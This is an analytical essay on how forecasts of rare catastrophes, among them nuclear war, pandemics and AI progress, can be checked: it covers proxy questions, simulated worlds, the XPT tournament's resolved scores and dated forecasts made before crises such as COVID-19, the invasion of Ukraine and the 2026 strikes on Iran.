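Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, argue that people who forecast nuclear war lack the data that forecasters normally use to calibrate themselves. Countries have used nuclear weapons in only one war, and that case is a poor guide to a modern crisis. Japan did not know that the weapons existed, so the United States could not have forced it to surrender by threatening to use them. Since then, nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises. With probabilities this low, a forecaster would need many cases of nuclear use and near misses to become well calibrated.

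The three researchers then tried it anyway. At workshops in 2024 they gave 36 people, including skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on particular countries, a set of imaginary crises in 2029. Each crisis had already killed 25 people and set the United States against North Korea, Russia or China. Participants estimated the chance of moving from one stage to the next:

1. another hundred deaths
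2. an alert of the adversary's nuclear forces
3. the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region
4. American use of a nuclear weapon
5. a nuclear strike on a US state

In one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last stage, all-out nuclear war, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, an observer would typically wait eleven seconds for such a war by one participant's estimate, and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. The estimates showed no relationship to participants' areas of expertise.

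Some of this disagreement comes from multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. A person who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets 1 in 100,000 for the last stage, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion. They differ tenfold on each step but 100,000-fold on the result. Kwong and colleagues attribute most of the spread to real disagreement about how wars escalate. They want forecasters to state their uncertainty prominently, but they don't conclude that people should stop forecasting.

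I think they are right in their central point that nobody can use outcomes to show that a 1% forecast of nuclear war is better calibrated than a 0.2% forecast, and no record on ordinary questions can fully make up for that. But indirect evidence, which can be gathered in several ways, can still expose bad forecasts.

### Checking something more common

One reply is to test forecasters on milder events of the same kind, such as border clashes instead of wars, or outbreaks that kill a thousand people instead of a million. If they give each event a 10% chance, 29 questions in which no event occurs are enough to raise doubts about their forecasts. These proxy questions are better for identifying bad forecasters than good ones. A team that gives every border clash three times its real probability probably doesn't understand how wars start, but even a team that forecasts clashes accurately may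 not know how often one grows into a war.

Forecasts of precursors, the steps that would come before a catastrophe, are more closely tied to the final number. Kwong and colleagues suggest paying more attention to nuclear alerts, which are relatively well understood because they have happened several times. Their participants gave a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary's nuclear alert, if one happened, would come before the crisis had killed another hundred people. Forecasters could build a track record by predicting whether and when alerts happen.

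The later steps would remain untested. Ten alerts without nuclear use would still be consistent with a chance of use as high as about 26% per alert. Forecasters may also be watching the wrong steps. On average, Kwong's participants gave a 70% to 75% chance that an all-out nuclear war, if it came, would follow the route they considered most likely. But in every scenario their choices were split among at least five routes, so many of them must have been too confident.

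A third reply is to pool forecasts across unrelated risks. If a team gives 1% to each of 300 independent events in war, disease, finance and technology, it should expect about three of them to happen. Seven or more would be enough to reject the team's numbers at the 5% level. If the true chances average 3%, about nine events should happen, and the chance of seven or more is about four in five. Overestimates are harder to detect. If the true chances average a third of a percent, the team's numbers would be rejected only if no events happened, which has a 37% chance.

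A weekly newsletter such as Sentinel's could collect 300 low-probability forecasts fairly quickly, though far fewer of them would be independent. Pooling them also tests only whether the average is right. If half of the events had a 0.1% chance and the other half 1.9%, a team that gave every event 1% would pass the test, even though it could not tell the likelier events from the less likely ones.

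Larger collections exist, but their questions have less to do with catastrophe. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* used an AI model to gather every resolved yes-or-no market on Manifold, a prediction market site, then excluded about a third of them because they lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders. Paleka and colleagues point out that many Manifold questions are personal, such as whether somebody will go to the gym that day. A good record on a thousand such questions might show that people understand what 1% means, but it would be very little evidence of what they know about pandemics.

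### Simulated worlds

The real world runs only once, so nobody can observe the probability of an event directly. Kwong and colleagues suggest asking the players in war games for probabilities as the game goes on, but each game would produce only one outcome to score. A computer simulation can start from the same point a thousand times, which lets researchers compare a forecast with the actual probability.

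Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) built such a test for AI models in *ForecastBench-Sim*. For rare events they used Micropolis, an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, in which fires and plane crashes strike at random. They ran 15 cities without a player and paused each at game years 20 and 30. The models read a report on each city's state and history, then estimated the chances of various events over the next three to ten game years. The researchers restarted each paused city 1,000 times with different random numbers. If an event happened in 20 of those replays, they took its true chance to be 2%.

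Lee and colleagues called a question a tail question if the event happened in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of them. Of the 3,000 yes-or-no questions, 940 qualified. They scored forecasts on these questions in "excess bits", which measure how much worse a forecast's expected log score is than that of somebody who knew the true chance. Freya's forecast of 0.1% for an event with a true chance of 2% scores 0.059 excess bits. The opposite mistake, saying 2% when the true chance is 0.1%, scores 0.023, although the two mistakes would be equally bad under the Brier score.

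All 24 models overestimated the rare events. The true chances averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None of them beat a constant forecast of 5%, though whoever chose that number would have needed to know that every tail question was at or below it. Sixteen did beat a simple base rate taken from the other cities. More capable models overshot less, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked. (They also ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting available, so the results may understate what the models can do.)

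The pattern was similar in FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game based on Civilization. True chances averaged 2% on its 300 tail questions, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. The nine models that beat the base rate were the ones that gave the lowest forecasts overall, which made them less accurate on the ordinary questions. They probably beat it because they gave fewer high forecasts in general, rather than because they were better at recognising rare events.

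Some of the overestimation comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Suppose 90 events have a 1% chance and 10 have a 50% chance, and the report gives no clue which are which. The best possible forecast is 5.9% for all of them. Anyone who looks only at the 90 rare events will find that this forecast is about six times too high. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator uses details missing from the models' reports, so even an ideal forecaster could not always match the true chance.

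A thousand replays are also too few for the smallest risks. An event with a 0.1% chance has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 replays, and the researchers left questions about such rare events out of the tail set. But ten game years of Micropolis take only about 0.11 seconds on one processor core, so 100,000 replays of a city would take about three hours.

The models made a different mistake when they estimated amounts. In FreeCiv, they gave a value that the outcome should have exceeded no more than 25% of the time, but at the longest horizon the outcome exceeded it 56% of the time. Lee and colleagues then tested models on historical US measles data from seasons beginning between 1928 and 1962. In forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, the outcome exceeded the equivalent value 82% of the time. So models that give rare events too high a probability can also underestimate how large an epidemic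 will become, and the two skills need to be tested separately.

Lee and colleagues tested only AI models, but people could answer the same questions. IARPA proposed something similar in 2017 for its FOCUS programme, in which forecasters would read reports of computer-played Civilization games and the organisers would rerun the games to score the forecasts. If a superforecaster team gave 0.1% to events that happened in 2% of replays, the organisers could see the mistake within an afternoon, instead of waiting 15 years for 149 questions to resolve without the event happening. This would not test the team's beliefs about what a government would do in a nuclear crisis.

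## How did forecasts made in existential-risk studies fare once questions resolved?

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published the first accuracy scores from the XPT, its 2022 tournament on existential risk. The scores cover 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. None of these questions could settle how likely humanity is to survive until 2100, but the forecasters who answered them also estimated that likelihood. The scores are therefore the closest thing so far to a test of the forecasters who produced the catastrophe estimates.

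### How the tournament worked

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts. In the first of its four stages, participants forecast alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which draws on the results, describes how each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts.

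FRI rewarded useful comments and good predictions of other people's answers. It also promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates, so participants had a financial reason to take care over the questions that have now resolved.

Participants may not have had time to forecast every question carefully. One of them, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, had noted spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. At that rate, all 172 questions would have taken about 258 hours. The same person recalled often waiting more than a week for teammates to reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another commenter gives the dropout rates as 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. The experts who stayed were probably more interested in forecasting than most of their colleagues,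 so their scores may not show how well a typical expert would have done.

### A near tie between superforecasters and experts

Forecasters gave probabilities for some questions and amounts, such as the cost of hydrogen, for others, so their raw scores can't simply be averaged. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports accuracy in standard deviations, which show how far a score lies from the median participant's, relative to the usual spread between participants.

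On this scale, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between 50th and 43rd place in a field of a hundred. The difference was not statistically significant, since with about 80 people on each side, chance alone would often produce a gap that large. The result rules out a big advantage for either side, but the study could easily have missed an advantage of a third of a standard deviation.

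The educated members of the public whom FRI surveyed did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would rank them 97th out of 100. In FRI's survey of college graduates, the first answers about extinction fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, so similar answers about 2100 evidently don't imply similar skill, at least on questions that resolve within three years.

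A score in standard deviations only compares participants with one another, so it doesn't measure how wrong they all were. If everyone had badly misjudged the same question, most of them would still have scored near the middle.

### Losing to a straight line

In a more demanding comparison, individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. FRI says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

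The no-change rule has an unfair advantage on unlikely events. Suppose twenty independent disasters each have a 1% chance of happening before the deadline. A forecaster who gives each one a 1% chance is exactly right. But there is an 82% chance that none of them happens, in which case the rule gets a perfect score for wrongly putting every chance at 0%, and the forecaster does slightly worse on all twenty. The rule would also give the same forecast on the day before a war. Forecasters have less excuse for losing to a trend line, since people who have studied a subject should have some idea of when a trend will change.

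The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, enough to beat roughly 84% of participants. This gain from pooling was more than five times the largest gap between groups, so when choosing a forecast from the XPT, whether it comes from one person or many matters much more than whether it comes from superforecasters or experts. FRI found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

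### Too little progress in AI, too much in clean energy

Both groups erred in the same direction when forecasting AI progress, so pooling their forecasts could not correct the error. The table shows the probability each group gave to the level of performance that AI systems later reached.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
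| MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but both groups put every outcome below 50%.

If each percentage is the chance a group gave to AI doing at least that well, at least that soon, these figures allow a rough check on the forecasters' ranges. An 80% range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, should contain about three outcomes in four. The experts' range would have contained three, and the superforecasters' only one, the QuALITY result. A calibrated forecaster would miss at least three of four independent outcomes less than 3% of the time. But the same improvement in language models lay behind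 all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on clean energy, where they expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

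In all six cases the experts expected more change than the superforecasters. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which may be part of the reason the two groups tied overall. Six questions are limited evidence, especially since FRI chose them from 38 because the results were surprising, but they suggest that superforecasters have no general bias against technological change. Doubling every superforecaster estimate of progress in response to the AI results would have made the hydrogen forecast worse.

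### AI forecasts made since 2025

The XPT's participants made their AI forecasts before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Later forecasters knew much more about what language models could do, and FRI has been surveying some of them regularly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) sets out FRI's plan for monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists the scarcity of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

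In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other groups gave similar answers.

Recent AI results in mathematics make an Olympiad gold medal look like a modest achievement. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, found with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification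 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results.

One result can't show that the panel's median of 10% was unreasonable, but the arguments behind the low forecasts are more revealing. Many of these forecasters pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is a sensible base rate for human mathematicians, but it came almost entirely from years when no AI could have contributed. One expert quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, as saying in June 2025, seventeen months before the proof, that AI was very far from having anything serious to say about the problems. The more optimistic forecasters relied on recent evidence, such as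 the Olympiad medals and a claim by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving a Millennium problem.

Some forecasters gave low probabilities for a technical reason. The institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and they thought this made a resolution by 2027 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. They could be right about how the question resolves and still have been surprised by the mathematics. A reader can't tell from a low probability alone whether a forecaster doubted AI's mathematical ability or was relying on the waiting period.

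The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

Two later LEAP surveys show the same pattern. In November and December 2025 the panel forecast the best score that any AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast. A reader commented on that post that the score came from only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, but three different ones between them, which makes the jump look smaller.

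The other survey asked about time horizons, a measure that the evaluation group METR uses. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

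In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon had kept that pace from May, it would reach about 14 hours by the end of December, four times the median forecasts. (METR's doubling time refers to tasks that models complete half the time, so the true figure for 80% could differ.)

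Forecasters don't always fall this far short. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the best score had been 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model and 24% after. The median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, was 60% against a result of 72.6%, and the forecast for Cybench, which tests hacking, was 20 points too low. These forecasters expected very fast progress and were mostly right. The larger errors elsewhere probably came more from a reluctance to believe that the recent pace would continue than from a general inability to forecast AI.

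That reluctance seems to be fading, especially among superforecasters. LEAP's panel rates AI's expected impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who had answered both times, which halved the gap between the two groups. On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts.

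### High test scores and small effects in the laboratory

Research on biological weapons shows why it can be a mistake to raise all estimates of AI risk, even if forecasters underestimate AI.

FRI's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked experts when AI would match a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this after 2030, but tests showed that a model had done it by April 2025. The experts' median estimate of the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level, so their answers, taken at face value, implied that the risk had already risen fivefold.

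The randomised trial that Parry and colleagues used to test forecasters exposed the opposite error.

People underestimated how well AI would do on a written test of laboratory knowledge and overestimated how much chatbots would help beginners do lab work. The risk of an epidemic depends on how far that knowledge translates into practical help, and on many steps after that. A team that has underestimated AI's benchmark scores may therefore still overestimate the harm AI will cause. The trial was one experiment with novices, so it is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with a better model.

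### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had hoped that short-run accuracy would help settle the argument about long-run risk. If the most accurate participants had been much more or much less worried than the rest, that would have been a reason to move towards their view. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and participants' estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concludes that short-term accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

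With about 160 people, a measured correlation has a margin of error of about ±0.16. The true correlation could also be larger than the measured one, because 38 questions are a noisy test of skill. If skill explained half of the variation in scores and luck explained the rest, a true correlation of 0.2 between skill and worry would show up as 0.14, which a sample of this size can't reliably distinguish from zero. A true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.35, which would have been hard to miss. The XPT results therefore make a strong link between skill and beliefs about risk unlikely, but they don't rule out a weak one.

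The score also covers largely unrelated subjects, so someone who understood AI well but knew nothing about hydrogen would get a middling score. Accuracy on AI questions alone might correlate more closely with beliefs about AI risk, though a score based on so few questions would be even noisier.

More questions of the same kind would not necessarily help. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* notes that participants agreed much more about AI in the near future than about its risks. Avital Morris, writing with FRI, points out that if worried and unworried people expect the same results in 2030, those results can't show which group is right about 2100. If the worried gave an AI milestone a 30% chance and the unworried gave it 25%, reaching it would favour the worried by only 1.2 to 1.

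Karger and colleagues found that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, which limits what we can learn about them from short-run results. These participants may be right that danger will grow after a period in which everyone's expectations look alike, or they may have made extreme forecasts only where nobody could score them. Karger and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, and suggest that people on both sides looked for evidence confirming what they already believed as embarrassing feedback became less likely.

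Other evidence about reliability is conflicting. In the XPT, people who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. FRI hopes this ability will prove to be an early sign of long-range accuracy. But superforecasters were better at it mainly because they could predict one another, and they also gave lower risk estimates, so the pattern may mostly reflect which group people belonged to.

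A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed to weak evidence in the other direction. Samotsvety and Metaculus had done very well in a 2023 forecasting contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that people in the same community influence one another.

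The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030, and the two groups disagree on a few of them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, and if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to 1. The groups agree on public health, where both expect about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by 2030. That result will show whether they understood the risk of epidemics, but not which group understood it better.

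## What did the teams say before recent crises, and what happened?

On 20 February 2020, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave a 3% chance that the World Health Organization (WHO) would report more than 200,000 cases of the new coronavirus by 20 March. The count passed 200,000 on 19 March. Teams have since published forecasts during the war in Ukraine and before the strikes on Iran, with better results. They have also published many forecasts about disasters that did not happen.

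### COVID-19

Both the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid* and Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* record the 3% forecast. The Winton Centre, a Cambridge group that studies risk communication, adds that the superforecasters saw no reason to change it two weeks later.

The same question ran on the company's public site, where forecasters divided 100% among five ranges of case numbers. Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020) gives the WHO count on 27 January, the day before the question opened, as 2,798. The top range began at about 200,000, or 71 times that count. The public's final forecast gave 100% to the correct range, but the count had already passed 200,000 by then, so a forecast's date is needed to judge whether it showed foresight.

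An event with a 3% chance should happen about one time in 33, so the February forecast may have been reasonable. The March forecasts are harder to defend. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a weekly bulletin from a political risk consultancy, reports that in early March the superforecasters were as much as 96% sure of a total between 100,000 and 200,000. On 13 March they still gave that range an 86% chance, and anything higher 13%.

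The WHO had reported 125,288 cases by 12 March, about 7,000 (5.9%) more than the day before. A spreading epidemic tends to grow by a percentage, and eight more days at 5.9% gives about 198,000 cases by 20 March, just under the 200,000 threshold. Adding 7,000 a day gives about 181,000. Growth was also speeding up, since the previous day's rise had been only about 4.4%. A forecast near 50% would have been easier to justify than 13%. The bulletin itself noted that faster growth could easily carry the total past 200,000.

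The superforecasters were also slow to see what the virus would do to the economy. In Eurasia Group's bulletin of 6 March, they gave a 51% chance that the euro area would have no quarter of negative growth from July 2019 to the end of 2020, and a 37% chance that it would have one, leaving 12% for two or more. The economy shrank in the first two quarters of 2020. This miss had the same cause as the first, so it is weaker evidence about their calibration than a miss on an unrelated subject would be.

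Other forecasters did badly too. UnHerd describes a survey of experts on 16 and 17 March 2020, whose average guess was that the United States would have 20,000 confirmed cases by 29 March. The actual count was 122,653, which only three of the experts had included even in their worst case. UnHerd adds that superforecasters did better. Slate Star Codex defends them on similar grounds, noting that the stock market reached a record high on 12 February although investors had good reason to see the pandemic coming. These comparisons are a fair reply to anyone who thinks another group would have done better, but a hospital that had used the 3% forecast to decide how many masks to buy could still have bought too few.

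### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Forecasters had more warning in Ukraine, because Russia openly massed its troops for months before invading on 24 February 2022. According to *Predicting a global catastrophe*, the Metaculus community put the chance of an invasion above 50% on 18 January and above 75% on 19 February. In a poll three days before the invasion, only 35% of Ukrainians believed that Russia would invade.

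According to the same post, superforecasters gave similar numbers to Metaculus but reached them more slowly. This is one person's recollection, so it can't be scored like a dated forecast. Samotsvety's large winning bet on the invasion shows that the group thought the price was too low, but not what probability it gave. Someone who buys at 30% may think the probability is 40% or 95%.

Clay Graubard, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed about the war, ran a site that collected forecasts from Metaculus, Good Judgment and Hypermind. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* discusses his comparison and warns that the platforms' questions had different end dates. The difference may have mattered little, since Russia could not keep so many troops at the border indefinitely and would probably attack soon or not at all.

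Forecasters were much less prepared for the scale of the war. On 11 February, Metaculus users gave only an 8% chance that Russian troops would be in Kyiv at any point in 2022.

Many specialists had thought a large invasion unlikely because it would harm Russia so much. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* surveys their arguments and concludes that the specialists underestimated the regime's growing willingness to take risks. Superforecasters seem to have made a similar mistake. According to a Samotsvety forecaster's later summary of the superforecasters' own review, their main errors were relying too heavily on certain base rates and underestimating how big a gamble Putin would take.

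Another forecaster cited a rule of thumb from Good Judgment Open never to go below 5% when a decision depends on one person. The rule would have helped before the invasion, but it is a poor guide to events that stay possible for years, because a 5% chance every month compounds to 46% over a year.

### Nuclear weapons in 2022

A few weeks into the war, 13 Metaculus Pro Forecasters answered eight questions about nuclear weapons, each with a deadline at the end of 2022. They wrote comments, held two video discussions and could update their forecasts at any time. The table shows five of their medians as of 24 March, taken from Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022).

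| Event before 2023 | Median forecast | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Russia places nuclear weapons in Belarus | 35% | No |
| Russia detonates a nuclear weapon, tests included | 11% | No |
| A Russian nuclear weapon kills somebody outside Russia | 2% | No |
| A nuclear weapon detonates in Ukraine | 1% or less | No |
| Full-scale nuclear exchange between the US and Russia | 0.35% | No |

The other three questions were about an offensive American detonation, a Russian detonation in the United States and a Russian detonation in another NATO country. The median forecast for each was 1% or less, and none of the events happened.

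The Pros' average Brier score on the eight questions was 0.017, counting "1% or less" as 1%. That is close to the best possible score of 0, which anyone who answered 0% to every question would have received. The Belarus question accounts for 90% of the Pros' score, but their forecast on it was arguably one of their more perceptive, since Russia announced in 2023 that it had started moving nuclear weapons there.

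The "1% or less" entries also don't show the Pros' exact estimates, because the site accepted nothing below 1% on seven of the questions and many forecasters believed the true figure was lower. In their comments, they said a full-scale exchange was about half as likely as a detonation in the United States, which suggests an estimate of roughly 0.7% for the detonation.

The 0.35% estimate rested partly on a count of past false alarms. The Pros thought a mistake or false alarm was the most likely route to full-scale war. They counted at least two dangerous false alarms in 50 years, in 1983 and 1995, or about 4% a year. If false alarms were the only route to war, 0.35% would mean that about one in eleven leads to a full-scale exchange. Neither of those two did, so the Pros had to use judgment to estimate how often one would.

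By October Russia was losing ground, had announced a partial mobilisation and had declared parts of Ukraine to be Russian territory. Samotsvety's seven forecasters now gave a 5.3% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month, and 16% within a year. Soon after publishing, Samotsvety corrected an error in how it had combined the forecasts. It dropped the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the other five, so the result was sensitive to each of them.

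Judging by the two figures, the forecasters thought the danger was concentrated in the near future. With a 5.3% chance in the first month, the remaining eleven months had to average only about 1.1% each to reach 16% for the year. That puts the chance for the rest of 2022 at about 7%. A commenter pointed out that traders on Polymarket, a prediction market, put the chance of an offensive Russian nuclear strike in 2022 at 6%, so the team and the market were much closer than 16% and 6% suggest. A former senior US official had given Sempere an estimate of 20% by the end of the year.

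Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in that year or since, but one year without nuclear use is only weak evidence that 16% was far too high. Such a year has an 84% chance if the 16% forecast is right and a 98% chance if a rival forecast of 2% is right, so the outcome favours 2% by a factor of only 1.17. Someone who had thought the two forecasts equally plausible should now give the 16% forecast a 46% chance of being the right one.

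Changes in a team's forecasts can be more informative about its calibration than the fact that no catastrophe happened. Suppose a team gives many events a 1% chance each and later raises some of them to 16%. If the team is calibrated at both points, about 1% of all the events will happen, and so will about 16% of those it raised. It can therefore raise no more than about one in sixteen of the events to 16%. A team that makes such jumps much more often is miscalibrated, even if no catastrophe ever happens.

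Sempere raised this worry about Samotsvety's own estimates, which had risen since March. He thought the size of the increase suggested that the earlier numbers hadn't allowed for how much might change, and that the team should perhaps stay nearer 50%. Other members replied that the March forecast had covered only one month, and that the world might have ended up in one of the worst 10% to 20% of scenarios. A record of several hundred revisions, rather than one, would settle the argument.

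### The strikes on Iran

Sentinel's best recent forecast was about Iran. On 16 February 2026 its forecasters gave a 48% chance that the United States would strike Iran before April. A week later, after the US had moved a second aircraft carrier and many more warplanes towards the region, they raised this to 66% (range 55% to 75%). They also put the chance of a strike at 38% (25% to 51%) by 8 March and 79% (65% to 90%) by the end of June. The strikes began on 28 February, according to S&P Global (2026).

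Sempere reported afterwards that Polymarket's probability of a strike before April had been 20.5%. The squared error was 0.12 for Sentinel's forecast and 0.63 for the market's. Sentinel had reason to be confident, since the US had staged about three times as many aircraft as it had for its June 2025 strikes.

Sentinel also chose to make this comparison after it knew the answer. In the same issue, it recalled giving a 31% chance that Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would lose his position before April, while Polymarket gave 19.5%. The strikes killed him. In the issue of 23 February, Sentinel had recalled a 71% forecast, also correct, that the Supreme Court would rule against Trump's tariffs. Newsletter writers are more likely to look back at their successes, so these examples can't stand in for a full record.

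Forecasters were less successful at predicting how the war would go. They had thought the US had little desire for a long campaign, and on 9 March they gave a 61% chance that shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would recover to at least 75% of its pre-war level before May. On 20 April the strait was still largely closed. On 2 March they had given a 45% chance that Iran's regime would fall by the end of the year. By 20 April the newsletter mentioned only "a small chance" that it would be toppled. If that meant 10%, a calibrated forecast of 45% could fall that far up to 61% of the time, so the drop alone doesn't show that the earlier forecast was a mistake.

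David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had worried in public that Israel might use a nuclear weapon, and Sentinel's forecasters considered the question again on 16 March, in the third week of the war. They generally called nuclear use in the Middle East by the end of 2026 extremely unlikely, but some put the probability below 0.1% and others between 0.1% and 1%. Those forecasts can differ more than tenfold, yet if no nuclear weapon is used there by the end of the year, that will be almost no evidence of which forecast was better.

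### Seven Sentinel questions, scored

The issues of 23 February, 9 March and 16 March 2026 contain sixteen yes-or-no forecasts with deadlines that passed before December. The table scores the seven whose outcomes are clear enough.

| Issue | Event | Forecast (range) | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Feb | US strike on Iran by 8 March | 38% (25% to 51%) | Yes | 0.384 |
| 23 Feb | US strike on Iran by the end of March | 66% (55% to 75%) | Yes | 0.116 |
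| 23 Feb | US strike on Iran by the end of June | 79% (65% to 90%) | Yes | 0.044 |
| 9 March | Hormuz shipping back to 75% of pre-war traffic before April | 39% (20% to 58%) | No | 0.152 |
| 9 March | Hormuz shipping back to 75% of pre-war traffic before May | 61% (50% to 75%) | No | 0.372 |
| 9 March | Chinese invasion of any territory Taiwan controls before July | 0.8% (0.6% to about 1%) | No | 0.0001 |
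| 9 March | Full-scale Chinese invasion of Taiwan before July | 0.5% (0.2% to about 1%) | No | 0.00003 |

The Brier score is 0.153.

The two shipping results are inferences from news reports, not traffic counts. On 20 April, Sempere described the strait as still largely closed after a brief increase in traffic. AllMind AI's *The Weekly Preflight* (2026), a digest for the week of 4 May, treats a US naval escort through the strait as still only a possibility, and one that Iran might resist by force. It is therefore very unlikely that traffic returned to 75% of normal in the last ten days of April. According to S&P Global, shipping disruption was still among the conflict's main risks in July.

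A score of 0.153 is better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. It is also close to the average of 0.159 that a calibrated team should expect for these seven forecasts, since a calibrated forecast of p has an expected squared error of p × (1 − p).

Neither comparison means much. The two Taiwan questions add almost nothing to the total error, and without them the score is 0.214. The seven forecasts also cover only about three separate events. The three strike questions depend on the day the bombing began, the two shipping questions depend on another date, and an invasion of Taiwan's main island would have settled both Taiwan questions. One of these events, the closure of the strait, followed from the war.

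The score is sensitive to small changes in timing. If the strikes had begun ten days later, on 10 March, and the other answers had stayed the same, the Brier score would have improved from 0.153 to 0.118. The forecasters would have had no more insight into American intentions, but they would have avoided the penalty for giving a 38% probability to a strike by 8 March.

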